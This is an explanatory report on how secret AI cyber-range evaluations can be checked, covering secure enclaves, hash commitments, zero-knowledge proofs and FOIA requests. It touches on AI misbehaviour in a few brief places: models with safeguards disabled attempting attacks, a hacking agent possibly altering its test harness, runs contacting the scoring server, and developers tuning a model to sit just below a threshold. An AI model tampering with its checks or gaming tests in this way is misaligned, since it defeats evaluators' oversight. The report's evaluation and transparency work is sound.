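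Researchers had been publishing results on the DARPA data for years before Mahoney and Chan's paper, and many kept using the data, or a set derived from it, long afterwards. Publishing a test lets people find its faults, but someone still has to look for them, and others have to take notice. Contamination is also a bigger problem now than it was then.

A substitute is most useful if its owner shows how it compares with the original. The owner could run the same five models on both and publish both sets of scores. If the models ranked in the same order with similar success rates, outsiders would have some reason to treat results on the substitute as a guide to the secret network. They would still have to trust the owner's scores for the secret network. The owner would also need to check that the substitute, combined with public facts, doesn't identify the real site, because a copy with new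 names may still have a recognisable layout.

### Access to the model

An open range is of limited use to someone who can't run the tested version of the model, which may be unreleased or have its safeguards switched off. UK AISI and CAISI, for example, disabled the American models' safeguards for their comparison with Kimi K3. A university repeating the work with an ordinary account might get mostly refusals.

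Sometimes outsiders can't get the model at all. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes how Anthropic at first limited Claude Mythos Preview to a few major technology companies. Booz Allen, a large contractor, reports that every leading American provider it tested now restricts autonomous attacks. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused its attack requests because the firm had no specially authorised account or the provider did not offer one. A low attack score in Booz Allen's October ranking may therefore reflect the firm's access to a model more than the model's skill, and the ranking sensibly marks the models that refused.

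Open-weight models largely avoid this problem. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights, so other organisations can run the model on their own computers, where Moonshot can't quietly update it. UK AISI and CAISI also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so an outsider doesn't need a special version to repeat the test. There is a small doubt about whether the downloadable model behaves like the hosted one, because the institutes published their first results before the planned release of the weights. A careful replication would check this.

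Outsiders can therefore most easily repeat tests of models that are some way behind the best, but the claims that worry governments most are about models that outsiders can't fully test. AI companies could help by giving a few vetted laboratories temporary access to these models without safeguards, for use only on an isolated open range. The laboratories would have to protect that access carefully, since a stolen account would be valuable to a criminal.

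Testers can also help without involving the companies. If a tester runs open-weight models on its closed range and publishes the scores, another laboratory can use them to judge whether its own range is equally hard. The scores for The Last Ones, 17 steps for Kimi K3 and 11 for GLM-5.2, can already be used this way. A laboratory that builds a similar network could first run both models on it with the same cap of 100 million tokens. If both finished easily, the network would be too easy for a fair comparison, and the laboratory could make it harder before paying to test a leading model or using up scarce access to one.

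## Letting outsiders check without publishing

A tester who can't publish a range's design or run records can still have them checked under seal, which means letting an outsider examine them and publishing only the verdict. The examiner may be a locked-down computer or a person with a security clearance. The tester can also prove a few facts about a file mathematically without showing it to anyone.

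Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that AI developers worry about the security of their models, while evaluators need to keep their test questions from developers. When a cyber range replicates a real network, the owner of that network also has secrets to protect.

### Reviewers with access to the secrets

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) is a public summary of secret tests in which military teams tried to break into weapons under development. The Senate Armed Services Committee asked for the audit. GAO staff read test reports from 2012 to 2017 and interviewed officials, including those running nine weapons programmes. The Department of Defense checked GAO's report for secrets and cleared it for release, and GAO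 arranged to brief Congress on the classified findings.

GAO withheld the weaknesses, the names of the nine programmes and the list of test reports. It illustrated its points with a fictitious weapon and kept some examples vague. Readers still learn that testers took control of systems with fairly simple tools and mostly went unnoticed, partly because of poor passwords and unencrypted communications. They also learn that some tests were limited, since one team had only 41 hours with its system and another could not attack the contractor's networks that its system relied on.

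The report also includes the main objection to the tests. Some programme officials called them unrealistic because the testers received more information than an attacker would have. Test organisations and the NSA replied that the extra information makes up for testers having far less time and money than real attackers.

A range report could include all of this without exposing a network. GAO's main omission is numbers. It wrote that tests "routinely" found mission-critical weaknesses, but readers can't work out a success rate from that. The nine programmes were also chosen deliberately, so they don't represent all weapons. The audit is good evidence that serious weaknesses were common in the tests GAO reviewed, but GAO did not repeat any test, and the department under audit decided what the public could see.

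#### Other reviewers

**Inspectors general** audit and investigate their own agencies. They can often get records faster than an outside auditor, but they are less independent. The defense secretary can stop the department's inspector general from auditing certain intelligence and operational matters, but must then notify Congress.

**Cleared scientific panels** are better able to find technical faults. An agency asks a body such as the National Academies to assemble experts, who obtain clearances, study the evidence and write a classified report, sometimes with a public version. GAO's report cites one such panel's classified 2014 review of the US Navy's cyber defences. A panel may have no control over when its work is released. Homeland Security kept the Academies' power grid study secret for five years.

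**Intelligence committees** can summon agency heads to closed hearings and ask for documents. They have political power that a scientific panel lacks, but few members have the time or training to read a run record. The public may then hear a remark like Senator Warner's about Mythos without the evidence behind it.

**Allied institutes** have both technical skill and official access. CAISI reports that it worked with the AI Security Institute (AISI) to find security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and that both companies then described specific improvements. A published repair is fairly good evidence that the testers found a real fault, since a company gains little by inventing a fault. But AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the collaborations as voluntary, and the American testing framework does not require results to be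 published.

**Outside testers under non-disclosure terms** receive the model or the records and publish what their contract allows. In October 2026, US agencies including CISA and the NSA urged AI companies to be more open to "independent, external auditors" of their test controls. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, notes that the guidance is voluntary and reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a small group of organisations such as METR and Redwood Research. Testers who already know a company's systems can start work quickly, but if they need to be invited back, they have a reason to avoid offending the company.

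Non-disclosure terms can change. Partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding software flaws with Mythos, at first worked under confidentiality agreements that they had requested. Tech Brew reports that Anthropic later let them share findings with other companies and the public. A contract for a range review could set a date from which reviewers may do the same.

#### Who chooses the reviewers and whether they can disagree

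The word "independent" tells readers little unless they know who picked the reviewers and who could edit their conclusions.

| Reviewer | Who usually chooses | Can a reviewer disagree in public? |
|---|---|---|
| GAO | Congress requests the audit and GAO assigns the staff | GAO can contradict the agency, but individual auditors do not publish dissents |
| Inspector general | The president, with Senate approval, at large agencies | Yes, within secrecy rules, but the president can dismiss the inspector |
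| Scientific panel | The academy or the agency that commissions the work | Often, unless the agency classifies the whole report |
| Intelligence committee | Party leaders in the legislature | Members can publish minority views after a secrecy review |
| Allied institute | The two governments | Only if it can do so without releasing the other's secrets |
| Tester under contract | Usually the AI company or the range's owner | Only if the contract allows it |

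Dissenting views can still be published after a secrecy review. When the US Senate Intelligence Committee published the summary of its report on CIA interrogation in 2014, Republican members published their objections and the CIA published a rebuttal. Readers could see which conclusions the two sides disputed, even though they could not see most of the underlying documents.

For a range test, a dissent can be very short: "One of the three reviewers would have counted run 7 as a failure." This shows readers that the count is in dispute without revealing anything about the network. Before the review starts, the tester should agree to publish such statements, because it will have much less reason to agree once it knows what the reviewers think. It would also help if the tester picked one reviewer and an outside body picked another.

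### Results from a classified field: the nuclear classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the US nuclear arsenal, has already helped turn classified expertise into a publishable AI result. In 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier, a program that sorts conversations with its model Claude about nuclear subjects into harmless and concerning ones. It should pass a student's question about how reactors work and flag a request for help with a weapon.

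According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) supplied a list of warning signs, and the developers wrote more than 300 artificial prompts to test a classifier that detects such talk. The NNSA then checked whether the classifier's verdicts were right. Anthropic reports 96% accuracy in preliminary testing. It has used the classifier on real conversations and planned to share the approach with other AI companies through the Frontier Model Forum.

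The public gets the method and a score without anyone having to publish weapons knowledge. If the 96% score comes from about 300 prompts, its 95% interval is roughly 93% to 98%, so sample size is a smaller concern than whether the artificial prompts resemble what a real weapon-maker would write. The NNSA also helped refine the classifier, so its approval is an expert check by a partner, not an independent audit.

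The same method would suit some cyber questions. An agency could privately test a company's attack detector on invented run records and let the company publish the score. The method would be less useful for checking a claim that a model took over a classified network. Reviewers can mark 300 short prompts one at a time, but the evidence for a takeover is in a long record and in the condition of the network.

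### Hardware that keeps both sides' secrets

Few people have clearances, and many secure reviews require them to work in a special facility. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that routine checking will need technology that works at a larger scale. The leading candidate is the secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory stays encrypted, so even the computer's owner can't read what is running inside.

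The chip maker builds a secret into each chip. The chip uses that secret to sign a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the software it has loaded. Anyone can then compare this signed statement, the attestation, with the fingerprint of the software they expected. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a model's owner and an evaluator can use an enclave:

1. One side rents the machine. This gives it the power to switch the machine off, but no view of the other side's secrets.
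2. Each side requests an attestation and checks it.
3. Each side sends its code and its secret files to the enclave over an encrypted connection. It may hide part of the code if the enclave can confirm that the hidden part uses only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
4. Each side reviews the code it can see. Nothing runs until both approve.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

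If everything works, the evaluator knows that the approved code ran on the files in the enclave and that nobody copied the questions. Both sides still have to trust the chip maker, and the evaluator has no proof that the model in the enclave is the one the company sells.

#### The pilots

OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AISI. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Claude, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of AISI's confidential questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

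The 2026 pilots used real secrets. AVERI, an evaluation institute, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an industry body that produces AI benchmarks. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them. AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and judged them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. The technical report describes the procedure but gives no scores, so the pilots are evidence about the method but not about the model's safety.

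When Google announced the pilots in August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) wrote in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report in November qualified this claim. Google's engineers had not managed to run the model entirely on open-source components, so outsiders could not inspect all the code or confirm that it used only approved functions. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also could not rebuild some of the system software to check its fingerprint.

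The evaluators also relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation. Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and it was also the company the prompts were supposed to be hidden from. The hardware made a leak much harder than it would have been in an ordinary test over the internet, but the evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent. A different cloud provider or an independent verification service would have given them stronger assurance.

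#### Could an enclave hold a cyber range?

Isaac and colleagues suggest that the method will matter for cybersecurity tests and government evaluators. In March 2026, NIST announced joint research with OpenMined on tests whose data must stay confidential, including for national security reasons (*CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). Neither source describes a cyber range in an enclave.

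A range would be much harder to fit in an enclave than a list of prompts. The Gemini test used text inputs and outputs and ran on a machine with a single AI chip. An agent on a range sends thousands of commands to perhaps 20 computers over many hours, and all of them would need the same protection. Large models also need many chips, and Trask and colleagues leave clusters of enclaves to future work. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips in a cluster could leak information about a model.

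Another problem is that an enclave protects its contents from the computer's owner, but a hacking agent would be attacking from inside. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model altered its harness, the fingerprint would stop matching and the test would halt. But the system they describe takes the fingerprint as each layer of software loads, so catching a later change would require repeated checks during the test.

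It would be more practical to put the run records in the enclave after the test. An outside reader could send in a search program, the tester could check that it returns only counts, and the enclave could run it on the full records. The reader might learn that 2 of 12 runs contacted the scoring server, without seeing any machine names. This avoids much of the damage that redaction does to shared records. But it can't show that the tester loaded every record or that the records are genuine.

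### Neutral hosts with hidden test data

A simpler arrangement is to trust a third party with both secrets, the test data and the models. This host runs the submitted models on the data and publishes the scores. Developers never see the questions, so they can't train on them.

NIST opened such a service, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes two ways to take part. Data providers submit an unpublished dataset and a task, and model providers submit a model. NIST runs the models in the order it receives them, as capacity allows, and publishes each model's name, task, score and margin of uncertainty. The service started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes eventually to run hundreds.

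The three tests listed by NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* are image-analysis tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and none involves hacking. NIST protects submissions as controlled unclassified information, so AITE might one day hold a replica of a sensitive commercial network, but not a classified one. A classified version of AITE would need cleared staff, separate computers and AI companies willing to hand over their models.

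A public score from a neutral host shows that the same organisation tested every model under the same rules, but not that the test is good. Outsiders can't look for faults in data they never see. NIST's *FAQs* also caution that scores on these tasks may not carry over to new ones. A range's host could reduce both problems by letting a few reviewers inspect the network and by publishing each scenario after retiring it.

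### Commitments

A commitment lets a tester prove later that a secret file existed on a certain date and has not changed since. It needs only a hash function, a standard calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one letter changes the whole hash. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash or to find two files with the same hash.

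For a range test, the steps are:

1. Before the first run, the tester writes a file *F* containing the scenario, the scoring rule, the model version and the planned number of runs.
2. The tester generates a long random value *r* and keeps it secret.
3. The tester joins the two and computes the hash, *c* = H(*r* ‖ *F*), where ‖ means "followed by".
4. The tester publishes *c* somewhere that outsiders date and control, such as a newspaper or a public mailing list.
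5. The tester runs the test and publishes the score.
6. When the secrecy ends, the tester releases *r* and *F*. Anyone can compute the hash again and compare it with *c*.

The random value *r* keeps outsiders from guessing what the file says. Suppose the file said only "Success means reaching step *k*", with *k* between 1 and 32. Without *r*, an outsider could hash all 32 versions and see which one matched. If *r* is 256 bits long, the outsider would have to try about 10⁷⁷ values of *r* for each version.

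If the hashes match, the tester did not change the definition of success after seeing the results. For example, a tester who planned to count only full takeovers can't later count reaching the database as success. For a network that must stay secret for decades, the tester can show *r* and *F* to a cleared reviewer, who then publicly confirms that the hashes match.

A commitment does not guarantee the quality of the committed file. A file describing a range with a broken router produces a valid hash, and so does an empty file. Nor does a commitment prove that the tester followed the plan during the test.

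A tester could also reveal commitments selectively, for example by committing separately to eleven predictions, from 0 successes in 10 runs to 10 in 10, and later revealing only the one that came true. Keeping all commitments in a single numbered list, and opening or explaining every entry, would address this. The tester can add runs to the list by announcing each one before it starts and publishing a hash of its record as soon as it ends. Discarding a failed run would then leave a visible gap, although outsiders still wouldn't notice unannounced practice runs.

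#### Anthropic's hashes for undisclosed flaws

Anthropic has published commitments of this kind for flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found in real software. When it announced the model on 7 April 2026, more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so their details were under embargo. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives 15 hashes of reports and working demonstrations for flaws in web browsers, the Linux kernel, cryptography software and other targets. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

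Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a hash proves little until the file is released, noting that the committed files "could be empty".

Anthropic opened a larger public ledger in May. The next day, Coopersmith (2026) wrote in a public mailing list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, that the ledger showed 1,596 disclosed flaws. By 2 November, it listed 7,349 hashes and 5,087 disclosed flaws, 629 of which had known patches (Anthropic, 2026). When the disclosure period for a flaw ends, Anthropic publishes the original text so readers can check it against the hash.

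The "date committed" in the ledger comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or first listed the hash. To prove that a hash existed on a given day, a reader needs a copy that someone else had saved by that day. Coopersmith's message is the right kind of outside record, but it preserves only the totals, not the individual hashes.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what goes into each hash, including the project, the location of the flaw, a description and the steps to reproduce it. The list contains no random value. This is probably safe for most entries, because long descriptions are hard to guess word for word, but a random value would be easy to add and would protect the short ones. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before its release, the public sees only the hash, the date and the withdrawal. Withdrawals are still worth counting,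 because they may be the findings that did not hold up.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined 2,736 ledger entries for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. He found 202 marked as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, while Anthropic's summary page gave 421 as patched. Where both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated a flaw, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high and the maintainers only 51.3%. Valid hashes can show that the entries haven't been altered, but not which ratings are right. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its published totals after finding that many reported flaws were duplicates of others it had reported.

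### Zero-knowledge proofs

To check a commitment, someone eventually has to see the file. A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker verify that a statement is true without learning anything else, then or later.

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston applied the idea to disarmament in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). An inspector needs to know that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real warhead, but the owner can't let the inspector learn its design. They explained the principle with marbles. Alice has two cups and wants to prove to Bob that both hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number:

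1. Alice secretly prepares two buckets. If each cup holds *X* marbles, she puts 100 − *X* in each bucket.
2. Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket.
3. Bob counts the marbles in both buckets. If Alice was honest, he finds 100 in each, whatever *X* was, so he learns nothing about it.

If the cups hold different numbers, Alice can prepare a matching bucket for each, but she can't predict how Bob will pair them, so she has a one in two chance of being caught each round. If they repeat the game with fresh buckets, her chance of escaping is 1 in 32 over five rounds and 1 in 1,024 over ten.

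In the warhead version, one cup stands for a warhead that the inspector already trusts, perhaps one picked at random from a deployed missile, and the other stands for the object under inspection. Neutrons pass through each object into a set of detectors, which the owner has secretly preloaded with the "negative" of the expected image. The inspector chooses which set of detectors goes with which object. If both objects are genuine, each detector ends at the same total apart from random noise, and the inspector sees a blank picture. If one is a fake, parts of its shape are likely to show up. The 2014 paper reported computer simulations of this method, and a group including Glaser and Goldston later tried it on arrangements of metal cubes.

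#### Why a range run is harder to prove

The warhead method compares an object with a trusted example, but a range test has no trusted successful run to serve as one, and two genuine runs by the same model can look completely different. A warhead inspector also has a real object in the room, whereas the evidence from a range is a log, which a dishonest tester could write by hand.

A mathematical zero-knowledge proof could instead show that a computer did an exact calculation on hidden data. To cover a whole run, the calculation would have to include every machine on the network, every message between them and every word the model produced. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range used 73.1 million tokens. If a model needs 200 billion arithmetic operations per token, an invented but plausible figure, the model alone would perform about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. Producing a proof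 usually takes far more computing than the original calculation, so proving even one run would be extremely expensive.

Some important claims are also hard to express mathematically. Even a flawless proof would not settle whether anyone helped the agent, because that depends on what people did outside the computer, or whether the network resembles a real company, because that is a judgement.

Smaller proofs are more realistic. A tester could commit to 12 run records and a secret scoring rule, then prove that exactly 9 of the records satisfy the rule. Outsiders could confirm the count without seeing any of the records. They would still need evidence that the records came from real runs, such as a statement from a reviewer who watched the test, or signatures that trusted hardware added to each record as the agent produced it.

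## Getting government test results released

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a US agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. In 2026, a nonprofit used the law to request records on how the government reviews advanced AI models before release, a process based largely on tests of their hacking ability. By early November, the nonprofit had received more than a hundred mostly redacted pages and an index of records the government refuses to release.

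The nonprofit asked for rules, not test results, which are harder to get. Its case is still the best guide for someone who wants results, because the agencies had to list the records they found and name the exemption that covers each.

### What Executive Order 14409 makes secret

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it gave agencies 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director sets that threshold after consulting other officials.

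The other task was to create a voluntary framework for companies. Under it, a company can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that receive the model before everyone else. The order rules out mandatory licensing.

The order applies the word "classified" only to the benchmarking. It requires confidentiality for the models that companies hand over, but does not address whether agencies may publish the framework. Agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order names nobody to decide what is appropriate. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a researcher who is refused an assessment can't sue under it and has to use FOIA.

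### The publication halt

On 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI, the government's main civilian AI testing centre. A 26 June letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) cites that article and refers to reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. No official has published the instruction, and it is not in the order, which never mentions CAISI. CAISI and its British counterpart published their assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, so the halt either allowed exceptions or did not last.

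Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House to let CAISI keep working and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He also praised the NSA's expertise, acknowledged that adversaries might steal American technology, and wanted CAISI and the NSA to work together.

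His DeepSeek example is strong because anyone can download those models, so a foreign government learns little from an American report on them. The argument is weaker for an unreleased American model, because a spy could use a published score to learn which company's model is most worth stealing. A sensible policy could therefore treat downloadable and unreleased models differently.

Budd also wrote that the order lets the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. A more natural reading of the text is that the director has only the decision about the threshold. On that reading, a requester could argue that another agency can release its own assessment.

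### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework by the deadline. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. An unnamed official told Axios that the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

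Officials briefed invited companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would get the details. Axios later learned that the White House did not let people at the meeting scan or photograph the final document, so even these companies had to rely largely on memory. Companies had earlier received a draft and sent back edits.

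Most of what the public knows about the contents therefore comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios reported that the framework excludes open models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". The final version reportedly has no process for companies to tell the public about incidents that a model causes before its release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the tests as assessments of how well models can carry out cyberattacks.

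On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the document was still unpublished.

#### Secret tests and secret rules

The reasons for keeping a test secret don't necessarily apply to the rules for using it. A driving examiner can keep the route private and still publish what counts as a failure, and testers could do the same with a cyber range.

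| What is withheld | Best reason for withholding it | What outsiders cannot judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and solutions | Models could learn the answers, and some tasks may contain working attacks | Whether the test measures hacking ability |
| The threshold for a covered model | A developer could train a model to score just below it | Whether the government reviewed the right models |
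| The rules for a review | Storage and access arrangements might help someone steal an unreleased model | What companies agree to, and what follows a bad result |
| The reviewers | Foreign spies might target individual officials | Whether the reviewers have the skills and independence they need |
| The number of reviews and their outcomes | A count might reveal that a company is about to release a model | Whether agencies apply the rules, and how often a model causes concern |

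The case for secrecy is weakest for the last row. A half-yearly total, such as "seven reviews, two of which led to changes before release", would name no company or technique. Officials could describe the reviewers by agency and profession without naming them. They could also publish most of the rules with little risk if they removed details about where and how they keep the models.

#### Reasons and objections

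The White House gave no explanation in August and didn't respond when Semafor asked for one. Fortune (2026) said it was unclear whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid outside experts' comments, or something else. Companies may also have wanted privacy. The law firm Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* describes the order's confidentiality protections as critical for developers who want to stop their models from spreading further. But that explains withholding information about a model, not withholding the framework, which is a government document that applies to many companies.

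The objections came from people who disagree about how much regulation AI needs. Fortune (2026) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, called the framework a rulebook for protecting the public and objected that only technology companies could read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" in secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling".

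Semafor reported industry concerns that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for reviews because they don't know enough about what they would be joining. Since the scheme is voluntary, this kind of secrecy could make it less effective, whereas keeping test questions secret would not.

### The Protect Democracy case

Protect Democracy is a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government. On 7 August it sent nearly identical requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau.

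Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) lists six categories of records: the framework's full text, the companies taking part in it, the legal authority for it, and the terms, participants and legal authority for GOLD EAGLE. GOLD EAGLE is a government clearinghouse, launched in July, through which AI companies and others coordinate the repair of software flaws.

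The request left out the classified benchmarks and thresholds. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) states this and describes the target as the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture". The exclusion was sensible because it gave the government fewer grounds for a blanket refusal.

#### From request to lawsuit

Agencies normally have 20 working days to respond to a request. They must decide within ten calendar days whether to handle it faster. They do so if the requester's main activity is informing the public and the matter is urgent. ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The Treasury and the Commerce bureau missed the deadline for answering the request for faster handling. OSTP asked Protect Democracy to resend its request by another route.

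Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that takes effect before the case is decided. Its draft order (Protect Democracy, 2026) would have required the agencies to finish searching by 15 September, then hand over the records and an index of anything withheld by 30 September.

Courts seldom grant such orders in FOIA cases. *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (Florence, El-Mallawany and colleagues, 2026), the group's legal argument, cites several exceptions, all from cases where a public decision was approaching. For example, the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, won an order for records about the 2020 census before the count closed. The group's lawyers argued that Congress was about to decide whether to renew the legal protections GOLD EAGLE depends on, and that new models were passing through secret reviews every few weeks.

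They also submitted sworn statements from people who said they needed the records. *Declaration of Justin Hendrix* (Hendrix, 2026) supported the motion. Hendrix is the editor of Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit publication on technology and public policy. A California state senator also gave a statement.

Such an order speeds up an agency's response but doesn't decide whether the agency may withhold the records, so a requester can win the injunction and still receive fully redacted pages.

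#### The first pages and the refusal

OSTP produced 132 pages by mid-September. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that nearly everything of interest was redacted. The pages did show that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, were involved in the discussions.

In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. On 30 October, twelve weeks after the original request, ONCD, answering for all four defendants, said it was withholding everything it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* presented this as a refusal despite the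 September agreement, but agreeing on which records to search for, or when to respond, doesn't normally stop an agency from claiming exemptions.

The refusal came with a Vaughn index (named after a 1973 court case), which describes each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the index's contents.

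| Withheld record | Length | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 pages | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 pages | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may have early access | 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Even a complete refusal to release records can be informative. The framework is only seven pages long. Officials were approving trusted partners by 25 June, more than a month before they finished the framework, so the earliest approvals cannot have followed the final version. The 28 messages do not show how many models the government reviewed, because several could concern the same model.

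The index lists nothing described as GOLD EAGLE's terms. Those terms may not exist in writing, or the agencies may have searched in the wrong places. A requester can ask the court to examine whether the search was adequate. For legal authority, the government pointed only to the draft executive order, which it withheld. These agencies may have no separate legal memorandum on either programme in their files.

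Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions in the documents it reviewed for its report of 6 November.

#### How strong the exemptions look

**Exemption 1** protects properly classified information and is the hardest exemption to challenge in court. But in August officials described the framework as unclassified, which is hard to reconcile with this exemption. They may have been speaking imprecisely, the document may contain a few classified passages, or someone may have classified it later. Officials can classify a record after someone requests it, but they must consider each document separately and involve a senior official. Protect Democracy could reasonably ask who classified the framework, when, and at what level.

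ONCD's letter adds to the confusion by warning of "grave damage to national security", a phrase that matches none of the three levels of harm in the classification rules.

**Exemption 3** applies when another law requires secrecy. The government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects cyber threat information that companies share with it. The Act could cover a company's report of an attack on its systems, but it is much less clear how it covers a policy the government wrote itself.

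**Exemption 4** protects confidential commercial information. The government says it derived the list of trusted partners from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. This is probably its best argument, since companies ordinarily keep such lists private. A published list would also show thieves where to find unreleased models, though the index doesn't give this reason. Neither reason clearly covers the date of a message or the number of partners approved.

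**Exemption 5** protects internal government discussion, legal advice and communications with the president. It fits the draft executive order well, because officials wrote the draft before a decision and it reportedly discusses legal questions. The case for withholding the finished framework is weaker, because courts generally do not let agencies use the protection for internal debate to hide a policy they have adopted. Officials had also shown the framework to companies with their own interests in it.

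The privilege for presidential communications is broader and can cover final documents. But in 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified directive on foreign aid that President Obama had sent to many agencies, and criticised the idea of governing by "secret law". Protect Democracy could use that ruling if officials circulated the framework widely, but it would help much less if the framework really is classified.

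### Asking for separable parts

FOIA requires an agency to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. ONCD says it could release nothing from any of the 60 pages. That is easier to believe for a list of customers than for a seven-page policy, which would normally have at least a few general sentences about its purpose and scope.

A requester should ask for partial release in the first letter. Protect Democracy asked each agency to release every part that could be separated from exempt material, explain each deletion in an index, and, for partly exempt documents, estimate how much was exempt and say where it appeared. The last request is especially useful because an agency that has to give a proportion can't easily withhold seven pages because of one secret paragraph.

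For a cyber range test, the wording of the request can do much of the separating in advance. An agency doesn't have to answer questions or write a new report, so it is best to ask for existing records that contain the facts. A request might read:

> For each AI model that the agency tested on a cyber range between 1 June and 30 November 2026, I request records sufficient to show the test dates, the number of runs begun, completed and discarded, the rule for success, and the number of successes. Please remove the names of networks, products, vulnerabilities and techniques.

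The phrase "records sufficient to show" lets the agency provide one summary page instead of searching thousands of logs. The final sentence excludes the material the agency has the strongest case for keeping secret. If the agency still refuses, it has to defend withholding the counts alone.

Several other steps can help:

- **Choose the agency carefully.** A 1959 law lets the NSA withhold almost anything about its activities, classified or not. A request to NIST, of which CAISI is part, has a better chance of reaching an unclassified copy of a result.
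- **Ask for the markings.** Any paragraphs marked as unclassified are the obvious place to start.
- **Expect the AI company to object.** Agencies usually consult a company before releasing its confidential information. If the company has already agreed to publish the score, the requester should attach that consent.
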